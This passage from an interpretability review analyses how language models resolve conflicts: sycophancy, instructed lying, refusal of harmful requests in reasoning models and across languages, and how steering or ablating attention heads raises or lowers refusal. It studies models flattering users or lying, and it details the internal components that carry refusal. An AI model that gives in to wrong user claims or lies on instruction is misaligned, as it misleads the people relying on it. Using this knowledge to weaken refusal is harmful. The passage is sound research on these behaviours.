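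Pandey's controlled experiment gives clearer evidence that training can greatly reduce sycophancy while leaving the signal that probes detect nearly intact. Training two smaller models to prefer replies that correct a mistaken user reduced sycophancy from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B. The AUC of probes trained on sycophancy and tested on false statements changed by at most 0.026.

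Earlier stages of post-training do seem to change how the overruled answer is represented. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUC was 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Probes trained on sycophantic lies themselves exceeded 0.95 in Llama 3.3 70B, so the information is still present but in a different direction. Ying and colleagues applied the probes to the tokens of the reply, so some of this information could come from the model processing an answer it has already written.

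The shared heads no longer seem necessary at 70 billion parameters. Pandey replaced all 57 heads' outputs in Llama 3.1 70B with their averages, and sycophancy changed by 3.5 points (interval −10 to +17). Restoring these heads' outputs from runs with a correct opinion still recovered 13.1% of the difference between the two kinds of run, compared with 0.7% for random heads. Pandey attributes the contrast between the two experiments to redundancy.

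The way Pandey selected the heads could produce part of this result. The length of each list is the square root of the number of heads in the model, so

share of heads on the list = √N / N = 1 / √N

The removed heads make up about 7% of the 208 heads in Gemma 2 2B and 1.4% of the 5,120 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Removing a smaller share of the network may have less effect even if redundancy does not increase. In Llama 3.3 70B, averaging the shared heads also did little, which Pandey attributes to the low starting rate of sycophancy. But removing the direction raised that rate by 27 points, so it had plenty of room to rise.

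Pandey also compared logit-lens readings for runs that resisted the user and runs that gave in. The gap between them peaks and then narrows in Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, but in Llama 3.1 70B it keeps growing to the last layer. Pandey interprets this as a distinct override that becomes more distributed in larger models. But the gap could narrow even if the runs that gave in never favoured the correct answer.

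Redundancy among heads at 70 billion parameters is still plausible, but the evidence comes from two versions of one model. If large models do have this redundancy, failing to find the correct answer in a few heads would be only weak evidence that it is absent from the others.

### Lying on instruction

The idea that a truthful representation can flip inside a model is older than these studies. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told Llama 2 70B to answer easy true-or-false questions either honestly or with lies. Some probes trained on honest runs were about 90% accurate on lying runs until around layer 23 of 80. After that, the accuracy of many fell as low as 10%, and the directions learned from honest and lying runs became nearly opposite.

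When a question has two possible answers, a probe that is wrong 90% of the time becomes 90% accurate if its output is reversed, so the overruled answer has not been erased. On the four-option medical questions, however, a probe that always predicts the hinted letter rules out only that letter, which leaves three possible answers.

Copying the attention heads' outputs in layers 19 to 23 from honest runs into lying runs raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. On the full set of science facts, copying the outputs of 46 of those heads raised it from 4.4% to 83.0%. These layers lie at relative depths of 0.24 to 0.29, while the attention outputs that most directly favour one answer word come in layers 45 to 75. The model therefore seems to choose to reverse the answer well before it produces the answer word.

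Much of the computation that produces the lie also happens before the final token. The 83.0% figure required patching the last 25 positions. Patching the last five gave an accuracy of 35.2%, and patching only the final position gave 8.8%. A probe confined to the final token would therefore miss much of this computation.

Newer work on Llama 3.1 8B places instructed lying at a somewhat greater relative depth. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) disabled parts of the network while it lied about simple facts. Their results suggest that the subject of the question reaches the formatting tokens before the reply at around layer 10, the instruction to lie reaches them at layers 11 to 12, and the result reaches the final token at about layer 13. Setting 12 of the model's 1,024 heads to zero reduced lying to the level of its ordinary errors. *When Truthful Representations Flip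 Under Deceptive Instructions?* also finds, in a test with statements about cities, that internal features at layers 10 to 15 differ sharply between honest and deceptive instructions.

That paper infers from probes' ability to predict the instructed answer that deception leaves the facts intact. For a true-or-false question, this is almost guaranteed, because a reliable lie is always the opposite of the true answer. Tests of instructed lying with two options can show where the reversal happens, but not whether the correct answer survives when the wrong answer doesn't depend on it.

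### An experiment that would separate erasure from overruling

A better test would use four-option questions that a model answers correctly without a hint. Researchers would add a wrong hint, keep the runs where the model chooses the hinted answer, and arrange the letters so that the hinted letter can't be used to predict which of the other three is correct. They would then train a new probe for the correct letter on some of these runs and test it on different questions, at every layer and at several token positions.

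A probe that only ruled out the hinted letter and guessed among the other three would score 33%. A much higher score at the final token in late layers would show that the correct answer is still present there. If the probe succeeded only at the option tokens, the answer would still be in the network but not available where the model replies. A score near 33% everywhere would support erasure, though only of information that this kind of probe can detect. Researchers would need to repeat the test with the hint before the question, because a hint at the end can't alter the option tokens that precede it.

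A readable answer may still have no influence on the output. When Jayabahu steered the trained Gemma model along the direction that identified the true bit perfectly, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Researchers could therefore next suppress the hinted letter's signal at the final token, without adding a signal for the correct one, and see which of the other three letters the model chooses. The model would usually choose the correct letter if that answer had been overruled, but would choose the three letters roughly equally often if it had been erased. To rule out later layers fetching the answer again, researchers would also have to block the final token's attention to the options from the layer where they suppress the signal onwards.

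Kumarappan and Mujoo's feature experiment is the closest existing result. When they reset the features that group pressure had changed, the correct option gained less than a sixth of the probability that the wrong option lost, whereas an equal three-way split would have given it a third. This suggests that the correct answer really was lost at that position, but the test was small, and resetting so many features could itself have disturbed the answer.

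## Whether the conflict is settled before the first word is written

Nearly all the measurements so far come from one pass over the prompt and stop at the first word of the answer. But reasoning models first write a chain of thought that can run to hundreds of tokens. Each token takes another full pass through the layers, so a conflict that looks settled at the end of the prompt could still be resolved differently.

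For some prompts, the pass over the prompt does not settle the outcome. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same request can lead to a refusal in one run and an answer in the next. The two runs have identical activations until the first word is picked, so the layers in that pass can determine only the probability of each outcome.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) applied this logic to four reasoning models and 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. They generated five chains of thought for each request and five final replies from each chain. Replies that shared a chain of thought differed much less than replies that shared only the request. In gpt-oss-20b, fixing the chain made the outcome almost certain. The method can't locate the decision when a model always refuses, because the model might decide to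 refuse separately in each chain.

### Depth in the network and position in the text

A layer number gives the depth within one pass, and a token number gives the position in the text. The network's design links the two. An attention head in layer 20 reads the running vectors at its own position and all earlier ones, which contain the work of layers 1 to 19. It can't read what layer 25 wrote at an earlier position.

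A result from layer 25 can reach the early layers of a later pass only through the word the model writes. If the late layers make "illegal" the most likely next word and the model picks it, the next pass starts from the vector for "illegal", and every layer can use it. In a 32-layer model, a chain of computation over 100 generated tokens can run through 3,200 layers, but it must pass through a single word each time it returns to the first layer. The looped models that Azizi and colleagues studied also reuse their layers, but they feed back the whole vector.

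Locating the point where a model commits to one side of a conflict therefore requires both a layer and a token position. Restoring the losing side's signal might fail after layer 20 at one token but still succeed at layer 10 of the next.

### Harm in the middle layers, refusal in the late ones

Kompella and Mahajan investigated why a model that refuses a harmful request in English often complies when the request is in an Indian language. The model they studied, Sarvam-30B, reasons before it answers.

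Sarvam detects the harm in every language tested. A probe for the language of the prompt is 99.6% accurate at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18 (chance is 17%). In the middle layers, where the probe is least accurate, the harm directions for different languages nearly coincide. At layer 11, their cosine similarity is 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. However, the English direction is longer (37.4, against 22 to 25), so a weaker harm signal in the Indian languages may still explain part of the gap.

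The change that accompanies a refusal is nearly at right angles to this direction, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at any layer, much like the split that Zhao and colleagues found. The change also appears mostly in later layers. The average difference between refused and answered requests has a length of 2.2 at layer 4, 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, although some of that growth may only reflect longer running vectors in later layers.

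The late layers also use different components for different languages. At layer 11, five to seven of the ten experts most closely linked to harm in English are also among the top ten in each Indian language. By layer 18, at most two are. Kompella and Mahajan suggest this may be why refusal can fail in just one language.

They then added the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass and used the logit lens to track the log-probability of a refusal word.

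| Layer | Change in the refusal word's log-probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | +1.70 |
| 12 | +1.62 |
| 14 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −1.31 |

Most of the boost survives to layer 12 and disappears after that, although the paper describes it as fading within about two layers. Adding the direction at layer 10 again for every generated token restored refusals in the finished replies to 65% of the harmful requests that the model had answered (interval 50% to 78%), while the model refused only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same length restored refusals for about 13% of the harmful requests.

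Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model carries out its decision over the course of generation, not in one pass. The contrast between their two tests is weaker than it looks, because one measures the probability of a refusal word in the same pass and the other measures a whole reply. Without steering, the refusal word's log-probability at the output was −38.39, or less than one in ten quadrillion, so the model was extremely unlikely to start a refusal at that point. A single push could still have changed the next word of the reasoning, or left information in the upper layers that affected later tokens. A fair comparison would be to push once, let the model continue without steering, and count the refusals.

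A similar experiment on other models suggests that intervening at a single token can be enough to reduce harmful answers. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning models trained to imitate that larger model's reasoning. Adding a refusal direction at only the first generated token cut the rate of harmful answers from 49.2% to 15.0% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 7.4% in the 8-billion one. However, they intervened in every layer and used a refusal direction instead of a harm direction.

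In Sarvam, the repeated push restored 87% of missing refusals when applied at layer 5, 93% at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. These figures are rough, since the 80% at layer 10 does not match the 65% in the main test. Kompella and Mahajan place the decision at layers 11 to 12, a relative depth of about 0.6. However, they kept the strength of the push constant. If the running vector gets longer with depth, the same push is relatively weaker at layer 14, which would account for some of the drop. Because they repeated the push at every token, the sweep can indicate the layer of the decision but not its position in the text.

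### The cost of strengthening a refusal

A gradient-based attribution method traced the final push towards refusal to the experts in layer 18, Sarvam's last layer, with a score of +9.5. The attention heads in the same layer pushed against refusal almost as strongly (−8.9). This suggests that amplifying the experts or damping the attention could increase refusals. To check how much each change would damage the model, Kompella and Mahajan measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. A perplexity ratio of 1 means no damage.

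| Change to the model | Missing refusals restored | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the attention output in layer 18 | 54% | 1.09 |
| Cut that output to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Double the output of all experts in layer 18 | 50% (six prompts, degraded replies) | 2.16 |
| Triple the output of the one expert that every token uses | 0% | 23.7 |
| Make narrow edits to eight selected heads | 3%, as without any change | 1.01 |
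| Ablate four selected heads | 0% | 0.94 |

Halving the attention output is clearly the best option here, and it made the model refuse only one of 35 harmless requests. Cutting the output further worked less well, so the attention in layer 18 probably does more than suppress refusal. The results for single heads are weak evidence, because most of those replies hit the length limit before reaching a verdict. Repeating the harm direction upstream restored more refusals than anything in the table, but its effect on perplexity is unknown.

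Much of this recurred in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model. It complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English. Late experts again pushed towards refusal, and attention at layer 40 pushed against it equally hard. Damping that attention left perplexity unchanged. Amplifying the experts raised the refusal rate by at most 24 points, to 59%, before the text became incoherent. Kompella and Mahajan attribute the limited gain to Qwen3's lack of an always-active expert like the one in Sarvam, which they credit with changing behaviour with few side effects. Their own figures don't support that, since tripling that expert restored no refusals and ruined the text.

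They acknowledge that the claims about generation are based only on Sarvam, because the version of Qwen3 they tested does not reason before answering. They also caution that a language model did the labelling and that the rows of the cost comparison come from different sets of prompts.

### Two answers competing during the reasoning

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed the competition in sycophancy from one part of the reasoning to the next. They gave six models about 6,000 questions, half factual and half matters of opinion. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others a Stanford professor did. The prompts asked either for an immediate answer or for step-by-step reasoning first.

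Reasoning usually made the models less sycophantic. On questions that Qwen2.5 7B got right without a suggestion, it adopted the professor's wrong answer 84% of the time when it answered at once and 21% when it reasoned first. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 16% to 25% with reasoning. A lower rate doesn't always mean that the model kept its original answer. Llama 3.1 8B switched to a third option in 4% to 5% of immediate answers and in 31% to 37% of reasoned ones.

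To look inside Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 9B, Feng and colleagues cut each chain of thought into ten equal slices. After each slice they added the opening of a final answer, so that the next token had to be an option letter, and applied the tuned lens at every layer to compute

preference = logit of the answer given without a suggestion − logit of the sycophantic answer

Before the model writes any reasoning, and with no suggestion in the prompt, this preference stays near zero through Qwen2.5's early and middle layers and then rises steeply. When the prompt includes a suggested answer, the preference at the last layer already leans towards that answer. The lean is weaker when the prompt includes an instruction to reason, even though the model has not yet done so.

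When the model is sycophantic both with and without reasoning, its preference for the suggested answer grows as the reasoning proceeds. When reasoning corrects the answer, the preference moves from the suggested answer to the original one, and when reasoning induces sycophancy, it moves the opposite way. In cases without sycophancy, it hardly moves. Feng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy develops during the reasoning and is not determined by the input.

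The curves alone can't support that conclusion, because the groups are defined by the answers with and without reasoning. This largely fixes where each curve starts and ends, so a corrected case has to cross from one side to the other. The sizes of the groups are better evidence. On factual questions, Qwen2.5 changed sides in 358 of 1,611 cases with the user's suggestion and in 649 of 1,166 with the professor's. But the prompts with and without reasoning give different instructions, and the instruction to reason shifts the preference by itself, so some of these changes may have begun before the first word.

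The written text does not reliably show the shift. Most of the corrected chains of thought never mention the suggestion. In sycophantic replies to factual questions, the most common flaw was that the chain of thought supported another answer, or none, and the model then abruptly gave the suggested one. In those cases the suggestion probably influenced the answer directly from the prompt, which the last token can still attend to.

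In other cases, the outcome does depend on the model's reasoning. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, replaced the reasoning a model wrote under pressure with the reasoning it wrote without pressure. It reports that this corrected most of the sycophantic answers on a task that requires a lot of reasoning.

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for sentences in a model's chain of thought that lowered the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. He cut each chain after every sentence and let the model finish it 20 times. In a distilled Llama 8B, such sentences were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the chain. Across four models, probes for these sentences were 73% to 78% accurate at the sentence itself and 55% to 68% accurate at the end of the prompt, compared with 50% for guessing.

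Duszenko takes this to rule out a bias that the prompt sets in advance. But 68% accuracy is above chance, and he selected layers only from the last quarter of each network, while opinions reach Llama's final prompt token in the middle layers. He also found 1,462 of these sentences in 509 chains of thought, nearly three per chain, which is odd because the share of correct answers can fall by 50 points only twice unless it recovers in between. If the count is right, the models went back and forth between correct and incorrect answers, and few of these sentences committed them to an answer.

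### How much the first token predicts

The best evidence for an early decision comes from refusals. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes on the last layer of four open models at the first reasoning token. The probes predicted whether the final reply would be a refusal with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95, even among only harmful or only harmless requests. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply at its end.

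They also cut the reasoning at various points and sampled eight final replies from each cut. If q is the share of refusals among them,

continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q)

A prefix scores 1 if its replies split evenly and 0.19 if 19 out of 20 agree. After the first 20% of the reasoning, all four models already scored below 0.2. Of the sentences that seemed to reverse the model's decision, 71% to 92% had no significant effect on the final reply.

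This is good evidence that most of the reasoning changes little. It is weaker evidence that the conflict is settled before the first word, because the first fifth of the reasoning can contain many words. The probe may also be detecting how plainly harmful a request is, which would predict the model's decision without being that decision. The control classifier does not rule this out, because it used only the first generated word and not the prompt. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that features of the prompt alone can predict a good deal.

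Yamaguchi and colleagues examined the prompts on which the outcome varies most. In a distilled Llama 8B, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model complied. For one request about identity theft, the opening "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" led to near-complete compliance in 15 runs, while "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" always led to a refusal. The same openings had broadly similar effects in a distilled Qwen. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome settled more gradually. Both studies include gpt-oss-20b, and their results are compatible because the written reasoning can determine the outcome for borderline requests even if most requests are settled before it begins.

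Difficulty also matters outside safety. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answer early in the reasoning of two very large models when the question needed only recall, but they found signs of real deliberation on hard science questions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted from activations before generation whether a model would call an external tool. Steering the activations along the predictive direction reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test.

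When a probe reads an answer partway through a model's chain of thought, it may be detecting only the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5 4B puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 97% of the time, while a second probe identified the eventual answer 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing. In Qwen3 8B, with different questions and a different probe, the eventual answer was easier to read than the candidate about to be named, so the problem does not affect every probe.

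The same doubt applies to decisions that seem to appear at the last moment. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that can act or abstain. Probes on the first three quarters of the model's reasoning did no better than a classifier that saw only the text, but at the end of the reasoning their AUC jumped to 0.976. The paper warns that the written explanation may already contain the decision by then.

### Refusals that weaken or come back

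Two groups tracked refusal signals through the reasoning of the same distilled models. Yang and colleagues found a sharp drop at the first generated token. But Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found a signal that stays high until the last few tokens before the reply, then drops, most steeply in the deeper layers.

The difference probably comes from what each group measured. Yang and colleagues averaged a refusal signal over all layers, including the late layers, which at the first token are producing an opening word. In the last layer of one model, the logit lens gave "Okay" a probability of 55% and "Alright" 45%, and such words ranked highest whether or not the model went on to refuse. The drop may therefore reflect a habit of opening with these words. The opening word still matters because it becomes input to the next pass. Forcing the 8-billion-parameter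 model to begin with the word "Safety" cut harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5%.

Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refused harmful requests and answered ordinary ones, so it can't distinguish refusal from detection of harm. Its high score during the reasoning may mean only that the model still detects the harm. The drop in score at the end is harder to dismiss, because better-aligned models write the same closing tokens without a drop. Damping about 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they lower the score there, reduced harmful answers to below 10%. But the damping acts at every token, so this result doesn't show that refusal is lost at the last tokens. Cutting the reasoning short also made refusals more common, which suggests that earlier text contributes to the loss.

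A model can also return to refusing partway through a harmful response. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains a model to turn back from unsafe reasoning it has already begun and decline. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gets a similar result without retraining by inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer. "Depth" here means the length of the generated text, not a layer. The signal of harm at the marker becomes clearer as the harmful text grows longer. In these models, starting a harmful answer does not settle the conflict, because a change at a later token can still reverse it.

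## Whether refusal, sycophancy and instruction conflicts share one mechanism

The question of which layers resolve conflicts has a single answer only if a model resolves different conflicts in the same way. One component, or one direction in activation space, might determine which of two competing objectives prevails, whatever they are. Conflicts would then be resolved at the layer where that component or direction acts. If refusal, sycophancy and instruction conflicts depend on separate mechanisms, each has its own depth, and a result for one may not hold for the others.

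### Refusal and sycophancy in the same model

A small study posted on an online forum compared refusal and sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B. It used sparse autoencoders to find features at layers 7 to 25 and estimated how much each one contributes to the model's output. The refusal test compared harmful requests with harmless ones. The sycophancy test compared multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence claiming that three other AI models had agreed on a wrong answer. The strongest refusal feature peaked at layer 11 (a relative depth of 0.34) and the strongest sycophancy feature at layer 18 (0.56). No feature ranked in the top ten for both behaviors at any reported layer.

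The lack of overlap between refusal and sycophancy features is limited evidence that the two behaviours have separate mechanisms. No refusal feature passed the study's threshold at the reported layers from 13 onwards, so overlap was possible at only five layers, each with between one and nine features per behaviour. The two sets of prompts also differ in much more than the behaviour, since one consists of requests and the other of exam questions, and the method favours features that separate the prompts within each set. The top refusal feature responds strongly to requests about identity theft and hacking, so it may detect harm rather than refusal. The top sycophancy feature also responds to mathematical notation when there is no pressure.

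The gap in depth may come from the same difference. When Reblitz-Richardson removed harmful content from requests to this model, the refusal signal stopped falling between layers 14 and 16. Kumarappan and Mujoo's patches against group pressure started to work between layers 14 and 18. By these causal tests, the two conflicts are settled at about the same depth, and the peak at layer 11 would mark the detection of harm. But similar depths don't imply a shared mechanism, because many kinds of information reach the final prompt token in the middle layers.

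Changing one behaviour and measuring the other is a better test. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) reports that an intervention that lowered sycophancy did not consistently improve refusal of harmful requests, and that the opposite intervention raised sycophancy with little change in refusal. If a single mechanism favoured the user's wishes over other objectives, changing it should have affected both behaviours.

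### When an instruction competes with a refusal

*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* shows that adding neutral instructions unrelated to the harm makes models of several types and sizes refuse harmful requests less often. In Qwen3 1.7B, the only model whose activations the paper analyses, the directions related to refusal, harm and instructions share some information but not all, and the added instructions shift the geometry of refusal.

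In the steering experiments, a refusal vector computed from prompts without added instructions was not enough to restore refusals when the instructions were present. Vectors related to the instructions rather than to refusal did restore them. So refusal and instruction-following interact inside the network, and a refusal direction measured in one context may not work in another. This interaction could occur without a component that chooses between the two objectives. The instructions could weaken the refusal signal, or move the activations to a region where later layers respond to it differently.

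*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) studied a related conflict, between refusing and obeying an instruction about the form of the answer. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B answered many test questions in multiple-choice form that they often refused in open form. In Llama, the tuned lens shows the probability of the correct letter rising steeply at layers 15 to 18 in multiple-choice form, while the probability of a refusal word rises gradually from layer 11 to layer 25 in open form. The instruction to give only a letter caused most of the effect. Moving it between the system prompt and the user's message made no measurable difference, so its influence on refusal doesn't seem to depend on the instruction hierarchy.

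Epifantsev and colleagues propose that a fast route for selecting a letter suppresses the slower build-up of refusal, but their measurements at layer 11 are hard to reconcile with this account. At that layer, the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction is 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that the model usually refuses, and only 0.035 to 0.038 for the same questions in multiple-choice form. The model selects a letter at layers 15 to 18, which cannot affect layer 11 in the same forward pass, so the refusal signal was already weak before that selection.

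Their causal test has a simpler explanation too. Removing the ten heads that most strongly promote the answer letters raised the probability of the refusal word from about 0.0075 to 0.05, while removing random heads from the same layers had little effect. Softmax makes all words compete, so lowering some logits raises the probability of every other word:

odds before = 0.0075 / 0.9925 ≈ 0.0076

odds after = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

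The odds of the refusal word rose about sevenfold. If the letters hold nearly all the remaining probability, lowering their logits by about 1.9 (the natural logarithm of 7) would produce this rise without changing the refusal word's logit. The heads are in layers 24 to 31, where they probably help produce the answer. In Qwen3, removing such heads did not restore refusal.

### How far a direction carries over

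Even "sycophancy" may cover several mechanisms. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. It used simple sums and facts that the models knew. Each behaviour's direction was the difference between the average activation on examples that showed it and the average on all the others.

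In Qwen3 30B, which has 48 layers, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, which falls to 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise stays nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Vennemeyer and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and conclude that the three behaviours have distinct representations.

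For the two kinds of agreement, though, a single agreement signal would produce nearly the same curve if the model also registered whether the claim was true. Suppose the first signal adds a along one axis when the reply agrees, and the second adds t along a perpendicular axis when the claim is true. With equal numbers of examples for each combination of agreement and truth, the method gives

sycophantic agreement = (2a/3, −2t/3)

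genuine agreement = (2a/3, 2t/3)

cosine similarity = (a² − t²) / (a² + t²)

The similarity falls from 0.99 when t is 7% of a to 0.07 when t is 93% of a, so the directions diverge even though the model has only one mechanism for agreeing. The classification results are consistent with this, because the early layers separate agreement from disagreement before they separate true claims from false ones.

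Steering experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues don't settle whether sycophantic and genuine agreement share a mechanism. On average over Qwen3's layers, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points and the rate of any other behaviour by at most about 1 point, which seems to point to separate mechanisms. But without steering, the model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so a push towards agreement in general could also have raised only sycophantic agreement. For genuine agreement, they steered in the opposite direction, and a general push towards disagreement could have lowered only that rate.

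A harder test left more room for change, because the model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs before steering. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other, and the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9. These smaller ratios are better evidence for partial separation than the larger ones from the simple questions. The evidence that praise is separate is stronger, because praise did not rise when the researchers steered agreement, although it could have.

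*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) divides sycophancy differently, into accommodation out of warmth, agreement for social reasons and yielding to avoid conflict. It finds that the three have separable representations, whose structure, causal influence and expression in text emerge at different depths. Chen and colleagues found that sycophancy in response to bare doubt depends on partly different heads from sycophancy in response to a stated opinion, which also fits a family of behaviours better than a single one.

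Ying and colleagues show that a probe's failure to transfer between behaviours is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Their truth probes transferred well among five kinds of ordinary statement, such as facts, definitions and claims about fictional worlds, but poorly to sycophantic lies. Yet in Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on all the data together, including the sycophantic lies, worked on every kind. The tasks therefore shared a direction that training on narrower data had not found.

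Cosine similarity, the usual measure of similarity between directions, can also mislead because it counts every axis equally, though activations hardly vary along most of them. Ying and colleagues used a version that weights each axis by how much activations vary along it. This version explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. This is another reason to be cautious about the nearly perpendicular directions that Zeng found for social and system–user conflicts.

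A shared direction in a model's activations doesn't establish a shared mechanism. If one signal separates true from false in factual statements and another separates them in sycophantic replies, a probe that adds the two can succeed at both tasks even if no part of the network combines them. Ying and colleagues suggest this explanation for their steering results in Llama 3.1 8B. Directions specific to one kind of data slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, by 0.05 on average in log-probability, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. But they tested only ordinary factual questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the general direction affects sycophancy.

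### Is agreeing with the user a conflict of objectives at all?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that factual sycophancy comes from the same updating that a useful model needs in order to revise its answers when the prompt contains new information. On their account, the sycophantic model gives too much weight to an unsupported claim, and the user's approval matters less than researchers have assumed. They therefore question the assumption behind the comparisons so far, that a sycophantic model trades truth for approval.

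Researchers gave difficult multiple-choice questions to two models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), and kept the questions that the models answered correctly without a hint. They then added a claim that a plausible wrong option was correct, and varied only the source of the claim. All the models sometimes followed the claim, whether it came from the user, a friend, an expert or a textbook, but they followed credible sources far more often than the user. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When a professor and the user supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the professor. The user had somewhat more influence than an unqualified third party, so the user's role had some effect.

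Shapira and colleagues then varied whether the user would see the answer and could respond, or only a private grader would see it. The false claim had about the same effect in both conditions, and separate checks showed that the models understood the difference. This is good evidence that the models were not adjusting their answers to the present audience. Approval may still have helped create the behaviour, since training could have rewarded agreement until the models agreed regardless of who would see the answer. Both versions of the prompt also told the model that only factual correctness would count, which may have reduced any attempt to please the user.

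If sycophancy is a kind of updating, models that resist users should also resist good evidence. To test this, Shapira and colleagues included questions that the models had first answered wrongly, paired with a claim supporting the correct answer. Across all questions, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Prompts discouraging sycophancy lowered both rates, although they mentioned only the user.

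### Removing a thousand weights

To find out whether the two behaviours share parts of the network, Shapira and colleagues removed weights from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 examples in which each model gave in to a user and estimated, for every weight w, how much setting it to zero would raise the loss on the sycophantic answer:

predicted rise in loss ≈ −w × (gradient of the loss with respect to w)

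Removing a weight with a high score should make that answer less likely. The researchers excluded weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, or about one weight in ten million. None of the examples contained claims from outside sources.

Llama's rate of giving in to users fell from 57.4% to 37.5% on new questions with the same wording. Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network instead left the rate at 57.4%. Most general abilities changed little. The table shows how much claims shifted the models' answers before and after the removal, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability and the probability of all other answers).

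| Claim in the prompt | Llama, before → after | Qwen2.5, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 (−35%) | 16.37 → 9.42 (−42%) |
| Reliable source asserts the correct answer | 6.14 → 2.86 (−53%) | 24.86 → 18.72 (−25%) |
| User doubts a correct answer without naming another | 3.33 → 2.97 (−11%) | 14.05 → 8.53 (−39%) |

In Llama, the removal weakened useful corrections more than it weakened sycophancy. It barely changed the effect of bare doubt, although half of the examples used to pick the weights involved doubt. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the same model has distinct heads for that kind of pushback. Qwen2.5 doesn't show the same contrast.

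When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. That is less than the 70% to 85% overlap they got by repeating the original selection with new examples of sycophancy, but far more than would be expected by chance among billions of weights. The shared weights may do something basic, such as connecting the words "the answer is" with an option in the list. After the removal, the models could still learn new labels from examples in a control task, but that task contains no claims about which option is right, so it does not rule this out. The removal had no consistent effect on excessive praise of a user's work or validation of a user's moral views.

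This account explains why Sun and colleagues found the same head in Llama responding to persuasive appeals and to legitimate evidence. It also separates sycophancy from refusal. A user's wrong opinion leaves the model with two candidate answers to the same question, but with a harmful request the question is whether the model should answer at all, which updating on evidence doesn't settle.

### Context against stored facts

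Before most of the work on sycophancy, researchers studied how a prompt's content competes with a model's knowledge. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, chose the copied word in 96% of cases.

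The logit lens shows the copied false word overtaking the factual one after the fifth layer, and attention contributes more to its lead than the MLPs do. Two heads in the last two layers attend to the false word and lower its logit. When the model gives the factual answer, it is mainly because of this suppression. Multiplying these heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in the middle layers of Pythia 6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

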